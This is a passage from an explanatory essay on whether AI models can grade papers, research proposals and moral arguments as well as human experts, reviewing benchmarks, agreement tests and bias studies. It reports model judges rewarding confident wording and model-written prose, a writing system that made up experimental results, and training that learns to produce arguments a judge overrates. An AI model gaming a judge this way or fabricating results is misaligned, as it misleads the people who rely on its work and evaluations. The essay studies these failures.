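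Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, judge model reviewers more harshly, based on the written reviews instead of the scores. They compared human reviews with those of five automated systems on 600 recent papers from three conferences. Reviewer2, the best system at finding flaws, found 64% of the critical ones, such as errors in method, while human reviewers found 31%. Another system, DeepReview, gave the most constructive feedback. Human reviews had the greatest depth, a measure of how often and how well a reviewer backs up a claim.

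Reviewer2's lead is partly due to the method. Nobody has a complete list of a paper's flaws, so Phan and colleagues compiled a list from the human and automated reviews, using a model to remove invalid flaws. A system that raises many points adds many flaws to the list and then gets credit for finding them.

The study also found that human reviews differed between accepted and rejected papers on several measures, including critical flaws. Among the automated systems, only DeepReview's reviews differed significantly between the two groups, and on only one measure. The study calls this its strongest evidence that the systems lack human-level judgement, because they apply much the same standard whatever a paper's merit.

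That conclusion goes too far. A perfect flaw finder would find every flaw in both good and bad papers, so finding the same share of the flaws in each is not a defect. The human reviews also influenced the acceptance decisions, so the two were bound to be related. And since the comparison leaves out the systems' overall ratings, it cannot contradict the finding that scores from GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude separate accepted from rejected papers.

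*PRISM* used a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as its judge. When 15 senior researchers rescored material from 25 papers, the model's kappa with them was 0.69 for what a comment was about, but only 0.33 for how serious a flaw was. As with human graders, agreement was highest on the most factual question.

### Confident wording

A model can agree with humans on average and still respond to things that should not affect the score. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of their 504 papers in different styles without changing its scientific content. One version sounded confident, with words like "clearly" and "demonstrates", and another was full of hedges like "may" and "suggests". Model judges then reviewed each version separately. A paper counted as accepted if its score was above 4.5.

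| Model judge | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Only confident version accepted | Only hedged version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose scores were closest to the humans', was also the most sensitive to confidence. Three other models also scored the confident versions higher. It made little difference whether the English resembled a native or a non-native speaker's.

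The models' penalty for heavy hedging explains more of the result than the reward for confident rhetoric that Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, about nine times as many as the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the originals an average of 4.68, the confident versions 4.58 and the hedged versions 4.17. Adding confident words to the hedged versions further lowered the scores from all three models in the table, perhaps because the mixture read badly.

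No human reviewed the rewritten papers, so the experiment does not show whether people would have been fairer. Hedging can also weaken what a paper claims, so a reviewer could reasonably find "the method may work" less interesting than "the method works".

In a moral argument, a hedge is often part of the reasoning. The writer who opposes hospital fines says that it is wrong to punish people for what they cannot help. If the writer had said that it is usually wrong, the principle would be easier to defend but would give less support to a conclusion about all patients. A grader should notice both effects, whereas a judge biased against hedging would just take off points.

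Because all six models are biased in the same direction, averaging their scores would not remove the bias. A researcher can test a judge for it by comparing the judge's scores for plain and hedged versions of the same argument, as long as the hedges do not alter the premises.

### Judging research proposals

A research proposal has no results to check, so a grader must judge its reasoning and promise, much as with a moral argument. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time on 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would give 50%.

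The 77% does not mean that AI safety researchers usually agree this well. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers reading each proposal. At first, any two researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident in a judgement after discussion, researchers outside the pair agreed with it 68% of the time.

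Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from the clearest cases, keeping a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. To estimate human accuracy, they compared these answers with scores from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion. The preferred proposal also scored higher with these researchers in 77% of the 85 pairs that could be checked.

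The 77% is therefore the score another researcher would get, and a perfect judge would score higher. If the researcher who supplied the answer and the one who checked it were equally accurate, each would match the panel consensus on 87% of the pairs. A judge that always gave the consensus answer would then score 87%, or more if the strongly confident researchers were the more accurate ones.

Fable 5 scored well below all of these figures. But with 92 pairs, chance can easily move a score by ten percentage points, and by more here because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. Fable 5's score was just outside the range that guessing could explain, while the other models' scores, the lowest of which was about 41%, were inside it.

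The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Each proposal answered a short question about a research problem. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well the proposal answered it, but the models still gave this too much weight. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same one, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points. Some models also changed their estimate of which proposal was better by up to 25 points when the two appeared in the opposite order.

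Other errors would be hard for any judge to avoid. In the recorded discussions, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Without information about whose preference it is predicting, a model cannot reliably predict these differences. Another 17% came from misreadings by one researcher.

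Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* argued that neither the researchers nor the model had enough resources to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model could not search the web. Longer reading might raise both human agreement and the model's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the gap between them would grow or shrink.

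### Checking criteria in moral reasoning

MoReBench is the closest test to grading moral arguments. It has 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 weighted criteria, written with the help of 53 philosophy experts. Its model judge scored about 76% on macro-F1, a measure of how accurately it checks these criteria.

The reference labels for this comparison are yes-or-no answers, each recording whether one response meets one criterion. For yes answers, F1 combines the share of the judge's yes answers that are correct with the share of true yes cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for no answers, so a judge cannot do well by always giving the more common answer. If 80 of 100 labels were yes, a judge that always said yes would be right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 44%.

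If 80 of 100 criteria were met, a judge that correctly marked 73 of them as met and 12 of the other 20 as unmet would have a macro-F1 of 76%, an accuracy of 85% and a kappa of about 0.52. If half of the criteria were met, a macro-F1 of 76% would usually go with an accuracy of about 76% and the same kappa of about 0.52. That is about three times the average kappa of 0.17 for journal referees.

However, the judge's task is much easier than a referee's, because the philosophers who wrote the rubric had already decided what a good response should contain and how much each part should count. Their weights determine how many points to deduct for a gap, which is the kind of question Ruth and Paul disagreed about.

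A model could check a rubric's criteria perfectly without being able to grade a moral argument as a philosopher would. Its total score would reproduce the opinion of the expert who wrote the rubric and the one who reviewed it. If the rubric left out something important, such as whether the conclusion covers more cases than the premises do, the model could not take it into account.

Errors on single criteria also add up. Suppose two responses to a dilemma meet 16 and 18 of its 23 equally weighted criteria, and the judge is right 85% of the time, as in the example. If its errors are independent, it will put the two responses in the wrong order about one time in five. It will seldom do so when the responses meet 8 and 18 criteria. A judge this accurate can separate weak reasoning from strong, or compare two models over hundreds of dilemmas, but its scores on a single dilemma don't reliably show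 which of two competent arguments is better.

To find out whether a model can do more than check criteria, researchers would have to compare its overall grades with those of several philosophers on the same moral arguments. The philosophers' agreement with one another would set the ceiling for the model's agreement with them. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a correlation of 0.45 between the model and one philosopher is close to the ceiling or far below it.

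## Should model judges be held to a higher standard than human experts?

Suppose a model's scores for moral arguments agree with philosophers' scores as closely as the philosophers' scores agree with one another. Whether that is good enough depends partly on the model's job. Serving as one of five judges on a panel is a much smaller job than grading every argument a company uses to train its next model.

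### Parity with one expert

The case for holding model judges to the same standard as human experts is that the alternative to a model is usually another person. If researchers would accept grades from a sixth philosopher who agrees with the other five as well as those five agree with each other, there is no obvious reason to refuse equally good grades from a model that costs far less.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a statistical test:

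1. At least three people and the model grade the same texts. Between 50 and 100 texts are usually enough.
2. The researchers leave out one person. For each text, they measure how far that person's score is from the scores of the people who remain, and how far the model's score is from them.
3. They count the share of texts on which the model is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. A tie counts for both.
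4. They subtract a margin from the person's share, because the model is cheaper. The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model beats the person if its share is significantly larger than what remains.
5. They repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several significance tests at once.
6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

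For example, suppose Ruth gives an argument 7, Paul gives it 4, a third philosopher, Amina, gives it 6, and the model gives it 5. The distance is the square root of the average squared difference. Paul's distance from Ruth and Amina is √((3² + 2²)/2), or 2.55, and the model's is √((2² + 1²)/2), or 1.58, so the model is closer to them than Paul is. The model is also closer to Paul and Amina than Ruth is (1.00 against 2.24), and it ties with Amina in distance from Ruth and Paul (1.58 each).

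The margin makes the test more lenient than it sounds. If there are no ties, the two shares add up to 1, so with a margin of 0.2 the model only has to be closer on significantly more than 40% of texts. With enough texts, a model that is closer on 45% of them would pass. Calderon and colleagues recommend a smaller margin when the human graders agree poorly.

A judge that ignores the text can also pass. Suppose five philosophers have a single-rater reliability of 0.34, and a judge gives every argument the panel's overall average score. If scores follow a bell curve, then on about 58% of arguments this judge will be closer than the fifth philosopher to the average of the other four. With 100 arguments and a margin of 0.2, it will very probably pass.

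Something similar happened in one of the paper's datasets, where people scored summaries on four qualities and gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small model with similarly lopsided scores, passed the test for consistency, although its scores across the whole dataset correlated with the human scores at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues see this as a kind of alignment that correlations miss, but they also offer a version of the test that corrects for lopsided scores.

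*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer test that a constant judge would fail. The test repeatedly draws three human scores for each text, replaces one with the model's, and compares the mixed panel's agreement with the all-human panel's. The model passes if it is clear that agreement falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement. If human agreement is 0.34, disagreement is 0.66, so agreement can fall no lower than about 0.27 for the model to pass. A judge that gave every argument the average score would lower it to about 0.17. The test also works when different people grade different texts.

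Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Even with the best prompt for each model, the models passed in only 95 of 201 combinations. On Scruples, a collection of people's verdicts on real-life moral anecdotes, human agreement was 0.38, and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.45. On a dataset about persuasion, every model failed, lowering agreement from the human level of 0.31 to 0.18 or less. A model that can replace people in giving moral verdicts may therefore be unable to replace them in judging arguments.

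Calderon and colleagues recommend using experts as the human baseline where possible, testing each quality separately, and reporting who the graders were, how they were trained and how well they agreed. Otherwise a researcher could help a model pass by recruiting weak graders. Omar and colleagues recommend testing only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1.

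The main objection to parity is that it judges the model only against the panel. As Omar and colleagues acknowledge, such tests cannot detect errors that the model shares with the human graders. If both overrated Kantian arguments, for example, that bias would not lower the model's agreement with the panel.

### One judge for millions of arguments

When a philosopher misjudges arguments, the damage is mostly limited to the few hundred that they grade. A popular model could grade millions and make the same mistake in all of them. Suppose a model takes half a point off every argument that hedges its claims. The penalty would remain however many arguments the model graded, whereas among a thousand philosophers most of the effect would cancel out, because some would penalise hedging and others would reward it.

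Authors would also lose their second chances. Submitting a rejected paper to another journal helps only because another referee may judge it differently. If every journal used the same model, and it always gave a paper the same score, a paper rejected by one journal would be rejected by all of them.

Training makes the problem worse. Snoswell and colleagues point out that good evaluations of moral reasoning could be used to train models to behave better, but training also rewards whatever the judge overrates. Suppose a model writes 100 versions of an argument and keeps the one with the highest score. The versions differ in quality with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. The chosen version will score about 2.8 points above the average version but be only about 0.6 points better. If training repeats this selection thousands of times,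 the model will learn to write arguments that the judge overrates.

These are good reasons to demand more of a model than of a person, but a higher standard can mean using a worse grader. If a model's scores are as reliable as the combined scores of two referees, rejecting it in favour of one referee makes grading less reliable. A mistake that a model repeats everywhere is also easier to find than the separate quirks of a thousand philosophers, and the developer may be able to fix it once for everyone.

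### Five models are not five philosophers

A natural compromise is to use several models, as a journal uses several referees. But averaging works well only if the graders make different mistakes. If c is the correlation between any two graders' errors, the Spearman-Brown formula becomes

panel reliability = r / (r + (1 − r)(1 + (k − 1)c)/k)

If a single grader has a reliability of r = 0.34, a panel of k = 5 graders with independent errors (c = 0) has a reliability of 0.72. If their errors correlate at c = 0.6, the variance of their average error is 0.66 × 3.4/5 = 0.45, and the panel's reliability is only 0.34/(0.34 + 0.45) = 0.43. Adding more such graders could raise it to at most 0.46, which is below the 0.51 that two independent philosophers would reach.

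As with philosophers from a single department, the graders' own scores would hide the problem:

| Correlation between errors | Actual reliability of five graders | Reliability calculated from their own scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

No one seems to have directly measured how strongly models' errors correlate when they grade moral arguments. The closest evidence comes from moral verdicts. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people say whether the writer was in the wrong. For each dilemma, they compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did. The best single models were off by 25 percentage points on average, and pooling ten models reduced the gap only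 to 22 points.

If the ten models had made independent errors, pooling them should have reduced the gap to about 10 points or less. If the average model was off by 25 to 30 points, the actual result implies that their errors correlated at very roughly 0.5 to 0.75. This estimate may be a little too high, because chance variation in the human votes counts as an error that every model shares.

Running one model several times is unlikely to be better. In *ScholarPeer*, Goyal, Parmar and colleagues (2026) had automated systems review the same paper three times and measured how much the text of the reviews differed. On a scale where 0 means practically identical reviews, human committees scored 0.43 and the automated systems between 0.01 and 0.31. Part of the human figure must come from differences in writing style, and the measure does not cover review scores. Still, reviews that make nearly the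 same points probably make many of the same mistakes.

### Higher scores for model-written text

Models could easily share the mistake of overrating prose like their own. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM-REVal* with 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR. One AI system wrote matching papers from the same keywords, and another reviewed them all. The model-written paper scored higher in 66% of pairs and lower in 26%. The reviewing system would have accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. It favored the model-written papers even though the writing system had made up their experimental results, since running real experiments would have taken too long.

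People then compared the two papers in 15 of the pairs with the largest score gaps. They chose the human-written paper 57% of the time and the model-written one 33% of the time. Fifteen pairs are too few to show that people preferred the human papers, and the pairs with the largest gaps are where the reviewing system was most likely to be wrong. But people clearly did not share the system's strong preference for the model-written papers. The writing and reviewing systems both used DeepSeek models, so the reviewer may have favoured its own family, although the pattern also appeared when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 did the reviewing. Newer judges might do better.

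A writer can exploit this preference without improving the content. When Li and colleagues had a model rephrase 40% of the text in human-written papers, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the 6 needed for acceptance. Some of that increase may be deserved, since rephrasing can make a paper clearer.

They also found that, among the human-written papers, those that used more words about problems such as bias and risk received lower scores. Moral arguments are often about harm and injustice, so a judge that marks down grim subject matter would be unfair to many of them.

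### Planted flaws

The best reason to test models and people differently is that they fail in different ways. If a human expert gives an argument the same score in March and in June, that is some evidence of a stable standard. A model can be set up to give the same text the same score every time, even if it judges arguments badly. Yet of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, 28 assessed whether models' moral judgements were consistent and only 10 assessed whether they were reasonable.

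A better test is to put a known flaw into a good text and see whether the judge notices. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors were in the mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency of the papers, and ranged from subtle, such as a typo, to blatant, such as an abstract that contradicts the rest of the paper. Each reviewing system received one clean copy of each paper and three copies with up to four errors each.

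The table shows the share of errors that some of the twelve systems found. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, uses several models and checks calculations and citations with software.

| System | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 71% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence instruction | 61% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37% | 51% |
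| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence instruction | 12% | 11% |
| OpenReviewer | 1% | 2% |

OpenReviewer's result is the best argument against relying on agreement. Its scores agreed with human reviewers' scores almost as well as another human's would in the study by Żurawicki and colleagues, yet it missed nearly every planted error. It may have learned what papers with good scores tend to look like.

The clean copies matter because a judge that complained about everything would find every planted flaw. In the audit, less than 10% of most systems' complaints about the clean copies were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of those complaints were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

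The audit itself relied on three model judges from different companies, which ruled on whether each review had found each error. They were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 rulings. Zubeldia and colleagues take this as a sign of consistency, which it is, but models that make the same errors would also be unanimous. A person checked the rulings for only one paper.

The same method would work for moral arguments. In Singer's argument, for instance, changing "no amount of luxury" back to "no luxury" restores the slip that Ruth missed, and a good judge should give the changed version a lower score. A more blatant flaw, such as a conclusion that contradicts a premise, should lower the score more. Philosophers should grade some of the flawed copies too. The audit had no human reviewers, so it does not show whether people would have found more of the errors.

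Planted flaws only cover mistakes that everyone recognises. Zubeldia and colleagues left out novelty, significance and matters of interpretation because these generally have no clear right answer. Whether Singer's principle demands too much is a question of that kind. A model could catch every error in reasoning and still judge premises badly, so planted flaws cannot replace a comparison with philosophers' overall grades.

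### Style, conclusions and rival theories

Rewriting arguments in different styles, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues did with papers, shows whether a judge ignores style. To test whether it ignores the conclusion, researchers can write mirror images of arguments. The argument against hospital fines has this counterpart:

> Hospitals should fine patients who miss appointments. Some could easily have cancelled, and it is right to charge people for costs they could have avoided.

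Both arguments generalize from some patients to all patients. If a judge gives one a 7 and the other a 4, it may be grading the conclusion instead of the argument. It may also be rating one principle as more plausible than the other, so a single pair is weak evidence of bias. A consistent gap in one direction over many pairs, with conclusions from across the political spectrum, would be good evidence of bias unless philosophers with varied views showed the same gap.

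Fairness to rival moral theories is harder to test. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that followed the larger of two groups of graders usually passed their test, so a judge could pass with a mostly utilitarian panel while ignoring the libertarians. Running the test separately within each group addresses this. When Omar and colleagues did so for 13 demographic groups that had rated the safety of chatbot conversations, only one of the four models that had passed overall passed in every group.

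But a single score can't always agree with every school. A judge that gives Singer's argument a 6 agrees with neither the utilitarians' 8.5 nor the libertarians' 3.5.

### One score or a range

When experts differ for considered reasons, a judge should report the difference. For Singer's argument, "about 8.5 if you accept the principle and 3.5 if you don't" is more useful than a score of 6. But when experts differ because one of them missed something, as Ruth missed the slip, a judge has no reason to imitate the oversight.

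Current models are not naturally good at this. Russo and colleagues asked each model about every dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts. The models' answers matched the human split well when people mostly agreed, but on the most divisive dilemmas the GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points, because they often gave the same verdict nearly every time. The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Ten values, such as autonomy and care, made up 82% of those the models mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up 35% of theirs.

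Asking a model the same question many times is therefore a poor way to find out how much people disagree. Russo and colleagues instead prompted models with different sets of values drawn from people's explanations, which improved the match with human judgements by 64%. A model judge could likewise grade moral arguments from several moral standpoints.

Researchers would have to test the range as well as the score. If a judge predicts that 80% of philosophers would score an argument between 4 and 8, about 80% of a new group of philosophers should do so. The range should also be narrower for arguments on which philosophers agree, since a judge could otherwise pass the test by always predicting a wide range.

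Omar and colleagues offer a variant of their test that fails a model for making a panel agree too much, because such a model hides real differences of opinion. That makes sense when the aim is to represent those differences, but not when it is to produce one accurate score. If human agreement is 0.34, the best possible judge, which would give every argument exactly its panel consensus, would fail because it would raise agreement to about 0.44, above the limit of about 0.41.

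### An acceptance check with five philosophers

Suppose a research group wants a model to grade moral arguments of widely varying quality. Five philosophers each grade the same 200 arguments, which takes 167 hours in total at ten minutes per grade. A single philosopher's grades have a reliability of 0.50, so the average of all five has a reliability of 0.83.

The model's scores correlate at 0.70 with the panel's average. After correcting for the panel's errors, they correlate at 0.77 with the panel consensus, compared with 0.71 for a single philosopher. The model therefore matches the consensus slightly better than one philosopher does, but not as well as two.

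The group also tests the model on rewritten arguments, flawed copies and mirror images. All the results below are invented, and the group would have to choose limits, such as 0.2 points, to suit its purposes.

| Standard | Requirement | Result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Agreement stays clearly above 0.45 when the model takes one of three seats | 0.53 | Yes |
| Higher | The model correlates at 0.83 with the panel's average, as a second panel of five would | 0.70 | No |
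| Higher | Rewriting arguments to please the model raises its scores no more than the philosophers' scores | Model +1.2 points, philosophers +0.3 | No |
| Different | The model marks down flawed copies at least as often as a typical philosopher does (80%) | 90% | Yes |
| Different | Added hedges that leave the premises intact change the average score by less than 0.2 points | −0.5 points | No |
| Different | Mirror-image arguments differ by less than 0.2 points on average | 0.1 points | Yes |
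| Different | The model agrees with philosophers from each moral school | Not tested | – |

The last test is missing because the panel is too small. Omar and colleagues' method needs at least three graders from each group, so even two schools of moral thought would require six philosophers.

On these results, the group could reasonably give the model one of the five seats. That would save 33 hours for every 200 arguments without making the panel less reliable, as long as the model's errors are independent of the philosophers'. The model's penalty for hedging would lower a hedged argument's average score by only a tenth of a point. The argument would lose the full half point if the model graded alone, or if the group filled all five seats with different models that shared the bias. The group should not use the model to train another one until it has fixed that bias and found out why rewritten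 arguments score so well.
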